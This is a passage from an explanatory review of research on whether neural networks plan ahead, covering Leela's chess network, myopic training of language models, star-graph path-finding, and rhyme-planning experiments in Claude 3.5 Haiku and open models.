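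These results show that look-ahead contributes to the probability of the winning move, but the move might have ranked first in an intermediate layer without look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after the second-last layer. Removing the one weight in L12H12 moved the winning move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so the correct choice in them depended on information from the future move. In the rest, other look-ahead routes may have supported the winning move, or heuristics may have been enough.

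In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took scores for ideas such as king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. They then calculated how much each layer's choice of moves would change a score on average:

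Δc = Σ p(m) [c(after m) − c(now)]

where p(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is the score. For example, if a layer gives 75% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that lowers it by 40, its Δc is 15 − 10 = 5. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

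They then steered the network against this preference. For each score, they used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that would raise the complete network's Δc, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the last layer, worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

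This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves helps suppress the solutions, but 71.7% probably overstates how many come back because of look-ahead. A puzzle's answer is often a sacrifice or another forcing move, so making the network more aggressive will produce some correct answers without any calculation. In the general set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to uncover. Steering also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

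The search that produces Leela's training targets solves nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, so the network didn't copy its mistakes from that search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on these positions, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. It probably learned from ordinary games that safe moves are usually better, and applied that preference to positions where it was wrong.

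This makes the forgotten puzzles different from the hidden ability in Karvonen's network and Maia-2. Those networks learned to predict weak players as well as strong ones, so a bad move could be a correct prediction. Leela's teacher would have found the sacrifice, and Leela's middle layers often ranked it first, but the full network chose another move.

A network can therefore calculate the right move and still play a different one. Imitation training adjusts a network based only on its final probabilities, so it doesn't favor look-ahead over the heuristics that contribute to the same output. If a preference for safe moves improves the predictions in most positions, training can strengthen it even though it sometimes outweighs a correct calculation. A network that plays a wrong move may still have looked ahead, so finding look-ahead inside it isn't enough to predict what it will play.

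The final layer improves Leela's play overall, adding about 600 rating points. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine, it recovered the forgotten solutions with enough search, but it needed more search when guided by the final layer than by the second-last layer. In puzzles the network already solved, the final layer made the search more efficient.

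## Whether next-token training rewards preparation for later words

Unlike Leela's network, which starts over at every move, a language model keeps the activations from earlier tokens and reuses them through attention as it continues the text. A calculation at one token can therefore improve predictions many tokens later. It is less obvious why a model would learn to make such calculations, since training scores it on one token at a time.

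### How the loss on a later word reaches an earlier position

Let ℓₜ be a language model's loss on the next-token prediction it makes at position t. In "The cat sat", ℓ₁ measures how well the model predicts "cat" from "The", and ℓ₂ measures how well it predicts "sat" from "The cat". The model predicts "sat" at the position of "cat", where its attention heads can also take information from "The". The activations at "The" therefore affect both losses, and training adjusts the weights that produced those activations to reduce both losses.

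The model uses the same weights at every position. If ∇ₜ stands for the gradient through their use at position t, the total gradient, leaving out a constant factor, is

∇L = Σₜ [ ∇ₜℓₜ + Σₖ ∇ₜℓₜ₊ₖ ], with k = 1, 2, 3, …

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient into two terms. The present term, ∇ₜℓₜ, improves the prediction of the next token. The future term, Σₖ ∇ₜℓₜ₊ₖ, changes what the model computes at position t so that later positions can make better predictions.

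The present term alone can reward some planning. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that thinking about the future can improve the immediate prediction, as when a model predicts the next move in a chess game. Likewise, a model that represents "accountant" early can better predict the "an" before it. The future term also rewards much that isn't planning. For example, a model might store the subject of a sentence to help it choose the right verb form later, without representing any particular verb in advance.

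### Cutting the future term

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much the future term matters by removing it. Their "myopic training" blocks the gradient from the loss at each position to the activations at earlier positions. The model can still read those activations, but training no longer shapes them to help later predictions.

Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish two explanations for why a model's activations help with later tokens. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something now that is useful only later. For example, it might look up "Austin" at the word "Texas", before writing "is". Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps the model predict both the next word and words a hundred places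 later. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but does not affect breadcrumbs. The resulting increase in loss, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, shows how much a model gains from pre-caching.

They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

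yₙ = zₙ Σᵢ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ)xₙ, with i = 1, …, 10

If the switch is off, the answer is xₙ. If it is on, the answer is the sum of ten sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can easily do this by computing sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer and adding up ten stored values in its second. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, and when p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten answers will use it.

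The ordinary network learned to compute sin(10xₙ) anyway. A linear probe could read the value after the first layer, and the probe couldn't have calculated it from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. At p = 0.01, the ordinary network's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero. Next-token training can therefore teach a network to prepare for needs that rarely arise. This preparation doesn't count as planning, because the network did not represent a future output.

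In ordinary text, the future term made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on passages of 64 tokens.

| GPT-2 model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Attention to earlier tokens blocked | 5.33 |

Reading earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there are few earlier activations to use, but worse later on. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to read the ordinary model's stored activations and optimize only its own next prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to give up little present accuracy to prepare for later tokens. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a model of this size does.

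Larger models seem to rely more on pre-caching. In the Pythia family of language models, the myopia gap widened as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started from Pythia's finished checkpoints, which had already been trained with the future term, and continued with either ordinary or myopic training. Some of the widening may therefore arise because larger models are harder to reorganise in a short period of further training. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not measure preparation for words further ahead than that.

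### Tracing features to their source

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines individual features and adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature learned at positions where it helps can also appear at positions where it doesn't. So a feature with no immediate use may not be preparation for later words.

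Othello-GPT provides a test, because many squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues retrained such a network and tracked how each part of the gradient contributed to its representation of those squares. The present term's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the future term and circuit sharing both contributed. Probes could read these squares, but less accurately than the squares that affected the next move. This helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tended to group together different boards with the same legal moves.

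In tiny language models trained on simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. That gap is about six times the one in GPT-2, even though GPT-2 is much larger. The experiments used different texts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but something besides model size must affect the gap. The tiny models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well without the future term, but they needed it to represent how far into a story a passage was. This suggests that the term matters more for the larger structure of a text than for its grammar.

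Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. They couldn't retrain it, so they removed one feature at a time from the finished model and measured how much its predictions changed:

Q = total change in all later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q indicates a feature that mainly serves later tokens. Features with very high or very low Q were more often related to code and other formal text. Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The map's reliance on a feature correlated negatively with the feature's Q at every distance, which is evidence against pre-caching being the main reason such tokens can be decoded.

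They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It does suggest that when a probe decodes a future token in ordinary text, the model usually hasn't prepared for that token. But the map learned what predicts later tokens on average, and a plan for one word, such as a rhyme, might use only a few features at a few positions and barely affect that average. Q also describes the finished model, so it can't show how a feature arose during training. A feature can also help predict the next token and still be part of a plan, as in the "an accountant" example.

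Monea and colleagues found signs that predicting the next token competes with storing information for later ones. They inserted an extra token after each token of the text and had the model make its prediction there. This left the original positions free to store information for later, while the activations at the extra positions soon became unavailable. The change lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the improvement grew from 0.042 to 0.068 across that range. Part of the improvement came from the extra computation, but a control model with the same amount of computation and no separation of the two jobs still had a loss about 0.02 higher.

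If the same features were always best for predicting both the next token and later ones, separating the two jobs should bring no benefit. The advantage over the control is small, though, about the same size as the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 lost by preparing for later tokens. The model may also be storing a better summary of the text so far, rather than predictions of later words.

### Short horizons in grammar, longer ones in path-finding

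How much a model prepares also depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compared transformers trained from scratch on sentences from an artificial grammar with others trained to find paths through graphs. It compressed all the prompt's activations, except those in the last layer, into one short code and the final activations behind each generated token into another, then measured how much information the two codes shared.

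In the grammar, the prompt's activations shared the most information with the first generated token and about a fifth as much with the tenth. In path-finding, the shared information did not steadily decline. On short paths with two nodes between start and goal, the activations shared more information with the second node than with the first, which the model had to write sooner. This would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network did.

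A simpler explanation is that the node next to the goal may just be easier to find in the list of edges. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues don't treat shared information as a direct measure of planning, and they did not patch the activations to see whether later choices depended on them. The contrast between the two tasks still fits the gradient argument, because the future term can only reward preparation that improves later predictions. Preparing far ahead improves them little in a grammar governed mostly by local rules.

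### Teacher forcing and the star graph

Next-token training can also fail to teach look-ahead when a task clearly needs it. In teacher forcing, the standard method, the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. For a problem q with the answer r₁, r₂, …, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that the correct earlier tokens a model is given during training can reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns to plan it. They demonstrated this on the star graphs that Xu and colleagues later used.

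*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example of the task. Three branches leave node 4: 4→8→2→7, 4→9→1→3 and 4→5→10→6. The model receives the nine edges in random order, along with the start (4) and the goal (7), and has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

| Next node | Path so far | What the model needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Which of 5, 8 and 9 leads to 7 |
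| 2 | 4, 8 | The only edge leaving 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | The only edge leaving 2 |

Only the first choice requires look-ahead. For each later choice, the model can find the latest node in the list of edges and copy the node that follows it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. A model that has learned the shortcut and guesses the first node has a loss of −log(1/3), or about 1.10, all of it from that node.

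That remaining loss does little to help the model find the solution. To choose 8, the model has to go from 7 back to 2 and from 2 back to 8, and learning only one of these steps doesn't improve its guess. Training on the later nodes could have helped the model learn the steps separately. But once the shortcut predicts those nodes perfectly, their losses are close to zero, so they send almost no gradient back to earlier positions.

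In the experiments, transformers and Mamba, another type of network, fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but solved new graphs about as often as chance, roughly 1/d of the time for d branches. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that the models used the shortcut by starting them on a randomly chosen branch. The models nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training the models to write the path backward from the goal made the task much easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct path so that the models had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but on some easier graphs the models found the whole path, including the first node.

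Frydenlund reproduced the failure and showed that the shortcut is only part of the problem. Models trained to output only the first node could not benefit from the shortcut, yet they failed in all 11 runs at every graph size. When the prompt listed each branch's edges in order and stated the start and goal before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded with ordinary teacher forcing. So the models could learn from correct answers to look ahead, but not when they also had to piece the branches together from shuffled edges.

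Natural text differs from these graphs in ways that may make the failure less severe. In an online *FAQ*, Nagarajan accepts that the failure depends on paths that don't branch, which make the shortcut perfect. A sentence, by contrast, can usually continue in many ways. Nagarajan also expects models to succeed when the training data mix easy and hard graphs, and Xu and colleagues' experiments with short and long branches are consistent with this. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer only a conjecture about stories. A novelist may invent a backstory because it will later resolve a conflict, but a model that is given the conflict and backstory before predicting the resolution may never learn that the author planned them together.

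### Training on a model's own outputs

Under teacher forcing, the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the future term rewards the model for storing information at one word that helps it predict later words, but never for choosing a word that makes later words easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind. A model can still learn to choose words that lead up to a later one, but only by imitating writers who did so.

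Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion, that models which continue from their own earlier choices face more pressure to plan, follows naturally from this. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward R for a whole output y is

∇E[R] = E[ R Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The same R multiplies the term for every token, so an early word gets credit for a success that came much later. If the model in the example starts with 5, it will go on to 10 and 6 and receive no reward, because no correct token puts it back on the right branch.

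This difference can be smaller than it looks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proved that when the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one, each step of this method has the same loss as supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced. In the paper's path-finding experiments, reinforcement learning did better because the model kept discovering correct paths that were missing from the original data. A star graph has only one correct path to each goal, so a model trained this way would learn from the same answers it failed to learn from before. Nagarajan does expect reinforcement learning or written reasoning to solve the task. If they do, the improvement may come from being able to write out intermediate steps.

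Training on a model's own outputs may need to penalise failures as well as repeat successes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a method that discards a model's failures and applies supervised training to its successes. Both methods produced steps beyond the basic ones in the task's grammar. With the supervised method, most of these new steps were invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning suppressed the invalid ones and increasingly favoured valid ones. A successful output can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and supervised training then teaches the model to repeat it.

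Training a model to predict several future tokens at once can also push it to look further ahead, without using its own outputs. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues write in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) that this method mostly captures short-range dependencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found no consistent difference in planning between models trained this way and ordinary next-token models.

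The hypothesis that training on its own outputs helps a model learn to look ahead is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues measured whether a one-layer transformer found correct paths, and their theory assumes that it chooses each node from only the current node and the target. Such a network could improve by learning a better table of next steps, without looking ahead. The tree network learned look-ahead from fixed examples, so a model doesn't have to train on its own outputs to acquire it. A direct test would train two identical networks on the same task, one on fixed answers and the other on its own attempts, then use patching to compare how far ahead each looks.

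## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An average over ordinary text could hide preparation in the few places where it matters most, such as rhyming verse. A language model can't revise earlier words, so it may reach the end of a line with no word that both rhymes and makes sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, wrote the second line of a couplet. They found features for possible rhyme words at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

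Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it needed one.

### How an attribution graph is made

The neurons in a language model's MLPs tend to respond to many unrelated things, so a computation traced from neuron to neuron is rarely easy to understand. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using more interpretable features. Their transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, only a small number of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

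Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the activations of that layer's features are

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

where E_k is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

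ŷ_l = Σ D_(k→l) a_k, summed over layers k ≤ l

where the D matrices are also learned. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once.

Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, and they reuse the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

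Freezing the attention makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct routes from s to the target feature t. Suppose a feature for a rhyming sound has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "rabbit" feature, while another feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5 to it. They contribute 3 and −0.5, so the "rabbit" feature receives a total of 2.5 and activates if its threshold is below 2.5.

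An attribution graph shows these links for one prompt. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the ones that contribute little to the output, and researchers group the remaining features by hand. Anthropic estimates that understanding the resulting graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

The copy could still reach the right output through different steps than Haiku does, so a graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by changing the features' contributions inside Haiku itself. For example, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

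These checks support the graphs only in part. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graphs assign one feature over another and the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. But when they made the same change in the copy and in the original, the results diverged more with each layer. The way the intervention works also guarantees some agreement with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

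### Rabbit and habit

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku took the most probable token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" ran through the newline token between the two lines. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". If Haiku had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together just before the last word.

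Lindsey and colleagues first changed the features at the newline and measured the probability of the final word. Suppressing the planned words or the rhyming sound, or injecting others, strongly affected that probability. They then tried one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature found in another poem. It worked only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them at other tokens might be expected to do little. But the "green" feature was added from outside at every token, and if it simply made the model more likely to write "green" next, it should have worked at least as well just before the last word.

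The newline is a convenient place to store a plan because the model has little else to represent there. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information at newlines and punctuation marks. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network used the position of a comma in a similar way.

This is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the newline activated a group of features that usually precede phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording at that point to suit "habit". The couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

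In another test, Haiku rewrote the whole second line after each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. Suppressing "rabbit" led to a sensible line ending in "habit", while injecting "green" led to a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The second result suggests that the planned word guides the line independently of the rhyme normally used to choose it. A heuristic that favoured any word rhyming with "grab it" would have pushed the line back towards a rhyme.

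Haiku represents two possible endings for the line, and weakening one leads it to use the other. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show that it searches, in the sense of working out how each line would go and comparing them. The graph shows candidate words but no candidate lines. Both words could become active because they rhyme, with "rabbit" stronger because the first line mentions a carrot, and the model could simply use the stronger one.

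### Injecting words into other poems

Because a result from a single couplet could be a fluke, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

Some of the new lines read well. In one poem, Haiku had originally followed the opening line "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Another poem began "There once was a bot named Claude", and the same injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green."

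The second line is grammatical and ends with the target word, but nothing in it explains why the bot is green. Most of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues print reach the target by a similar formula. Three of the four "green" lines end with another adjective followed by "and green", and three of the four "rabbit" lines end with a comparison introduced by "like". The model may therefore plan little more than the target word and a stock phrase leading to it, and write the rest of the line much as it would have anyway. That would still be backward planning, but over a few words rather than a whole line.

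However, the experimenters chose these target words without regard to the poems. Haiku would probably never have ended a line about a chatbot with "green", and a human poet might not have done much better with that word. The awkward lines show how well the model can write towards a word forced on it, and it may write better towards words it chooses itself.

The 70% figure is also coarse, because it depends only on how the line ends, not on whether the earlier words prepare for the ending. One of the printed examples counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". If the feature represents the animal rather than the word, Haiku may sometimes plan a meaning and choose the exact word later. That would not be enough in a rhyming poem, because "hare" and "rabbit" rhyme with different words.

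A later experiment on a different model also produced awkward lines. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the carrot couplet to test Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model at the newline with the difference between the two activations.

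With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method succeeded only about half the time. One sample ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which uses both new rhyme words, as if the edit had made both more likely without selecting one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their edit "does not induce a fully coherent alternative plan". They suggest the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost when translated into words and back. Some of the awkwardness may therefore come from the tools for changing the plan rather than the plan itself.

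### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or it may have used features that the transcoder failed to learn. The 25-poem test can't settle this, because it shows only that an inserted word can guide a line. The model might not have represented a planned word there by itself.

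The same uncertainty applies beyond poetry. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call the examples a biased sample. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of the computation, and its error terms stand for unexplained parts. The couplet is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it provides little evidence of how often Haiku plans.

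A more specific gap is that the method does not explain why attention heads move information between positions. It freezes attention, so the graph shows only what information moves. This matters here because the "rabbit" features are active only at the newline, and attention heads have to carry their influence to the positions where the model chooses "like" and, later, "rabbit". Ameisen and colleagues give the simple example of a model that has read about "Aunt Sally" and must complete another mention of "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but omits the interesting step, in which a head finds that name because it followed the same word.

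The couplet's graph therefore doesn't explain how the model retrieves its plan halfway through the line. The standard interventions also hold attention patterns fixed at their original values, so they miss any effect a different plan would have on which tokens the heads attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

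*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Haiku study as qualitative and proposes simpler tests that can cover more cases. Hanna and Ameisen found that open models completing couplets often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

### Haiku did not learn only by imitation

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a production model whose training went beyond imitation. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* places it in the Claude 3 family. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, models in that family were pretrained with methods such as word prediction, then trained on human feedback and with reinforcement learning guided by a written set of principles. The rabbit experiment alone therefore cannot show that next-token training produced the planning.

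Pretraining could have taught the model to plan rhymes, because human poets often choose a line's wording to reach a rhyme. Representing the rhyme early would help the model predict that wording, just as representing "accountant" early helps it predict "an". In a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, also argues that pure next-word prediction rewards planning on this small scale. He accepts that modern models go through further training with a different loss.

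Reinforcement learning could also have contributed if it rewarded poems that rhyme and make sense. Later training might have created the planning, strengthened a weak form of it, or made the model use it more often when someone asks for a poem.

All the poetry experiments on Haiku used the finished model, so they can't show whether its planning arose before reinforcement learning. Tracing the same couplet in Haiku's base model would show whether a "rabbit" feature already guided the line at that stage. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have to look for the same kind of planning in open models.

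## Tests of word planning in open language models

Anyone can download an open model's weights and experiment on them, and many developers publish the base model alongside the instruction-tuned one. Five studies have tested open models for the kind of planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their results differ on how common this planning is and where in the text a model stores its plan.

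### Base models and distillation

Maar and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 11 base models and 12 instruction-tuned ones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters (the "9B" in "Gemma 2 9B" means 9 billion). Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used only base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and Ameisen worked mainly with instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and ran the base versions on two tasks. Ma and Rui don't specify which versions they used.

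A base model has had no reinforcement learning of its own, but it may have learned from another model. In distillation, a network learns to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas in ordinary pretraining it learns only from the token that came next in the text. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B and all the Gemma 3 models this way. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them partly on the outputs of larger Llama models.

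Distillation is still imitation, but like Leela's network, the student copies a more capable system. If the teacher plans, its probabilities for each word will reflect its plans, which could make planning easier to learn than from human text. Among the models Maar and colleagues tested, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 are closer to pure imitation of text, although Qwen3's training data included text written by earlier Qwen models.

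### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested their "an accountant" example on a large scale by giving Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each stopping just before the article. "A" was correct for 353, and every model did well on those. The two smallest models, 0.6B and 1.7B, always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size and passed 80% only at 14B.

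Once the smaller models had the correct article, they generally named the intended noun more than 60% of the time, so their mistakes don't come from being unable to produce the noun. In a second task, models had to say how many animals remained after some had left, using "is" before "1" and "are" before any other number. Small models computed the number correctly but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", which means they could work out the later word without choosing a verb to match it.

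In attribution graphs for the larger models, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that raise the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by setting the noun's features to zero in cases the model had got right, which made "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun's features had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default and need a plan only to override it.

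When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and strengthened the vector for "accountant" again, the effects became much weaker. Most of its influence on "an" must therefore pass through other features, rather than come directly from a similarity between the vectors for the two words. The models also have similar planning features for "is 1 dog left", where it is less plausible that they treat the phrase as one long word, as they might with "an accountant".

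Maar and colleagues used steering to test how models choose between "a" and "an". They wrote questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", then changed the activations at the end of a question with one answer to resemble those for a question with the other. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made all 23 models, including the base models, use "an" less and "a" more.

The two studies set different thresholds, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how large a model has to be to plan. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the expected direction, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model reliably chose the correct article without help. Hanna and Ameisen also found planning features in models that failed their test. Far fewer of these features were active when the 4B and 8B models wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an".

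Steering towards a noun could also work indirectly, by changing the article, which then changes the noun. Maar and colleagues checked for this kind of effect in Gemma 3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering the model towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never continued with "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number directly, at least for this question. Across the test set, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

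### Lines that lead up to a rhyme

A rhyme is a harder test because the planned word may be eight or ten words away. Maar and colleagues used ten families of rhyming words, such as words that rhyme with "night" and words that rhyme with "king". For each family they collected 85 opening lines and averaged the model's activations at the end of the line. The steering vector from one family to another is

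s = 1.5 × (average for the new family − average for the original family)

They added s at one token in one layer, using whichever combination of token and layer worked best. The token was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original one without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two of the weakest models at rhyming.

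To test whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line, cut the last word from the second, and had the model fill it in. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every". The model no longer has any reason to rhyme with "brick", so if it still tends to write "trick", the wording itself must favour that ending. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, which Maar and colleagues estimated from how often words from the other families appeared.

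Steered lines led towards the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led towards their own. This is good evidence of backward planning, because the wording of the steered lines fits the new ending.

Part of the mechanism is visible in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. After a first line ending in "brick", the model normally continued "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick". Steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it preferred "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues then ran the model without steering but copied in the outputs that two attention heads had produced under steering. They measured the gap between the scores of the first tokens of the two continuations. It was −2.6 normally, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed, so the heads recovered

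(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. In the other three couplets they tried, the figure was 59%, 66% and 93%. Both heads look back at the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line. But they have a noticeable effect on the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. The preparation may therefore cover a closing phrase more than a whole line.

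Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and found much less of it. The largest model they traced, Qwen3-14B, completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. Its attribution graphs suggest that the rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

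The researchers then turned down the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and turned up those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers cut the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and asked the model to finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. Wording chosen to lead to the new rhyme should have made that rhyme easier to reach, but the model found it equally often after either version.

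Several differences could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions:

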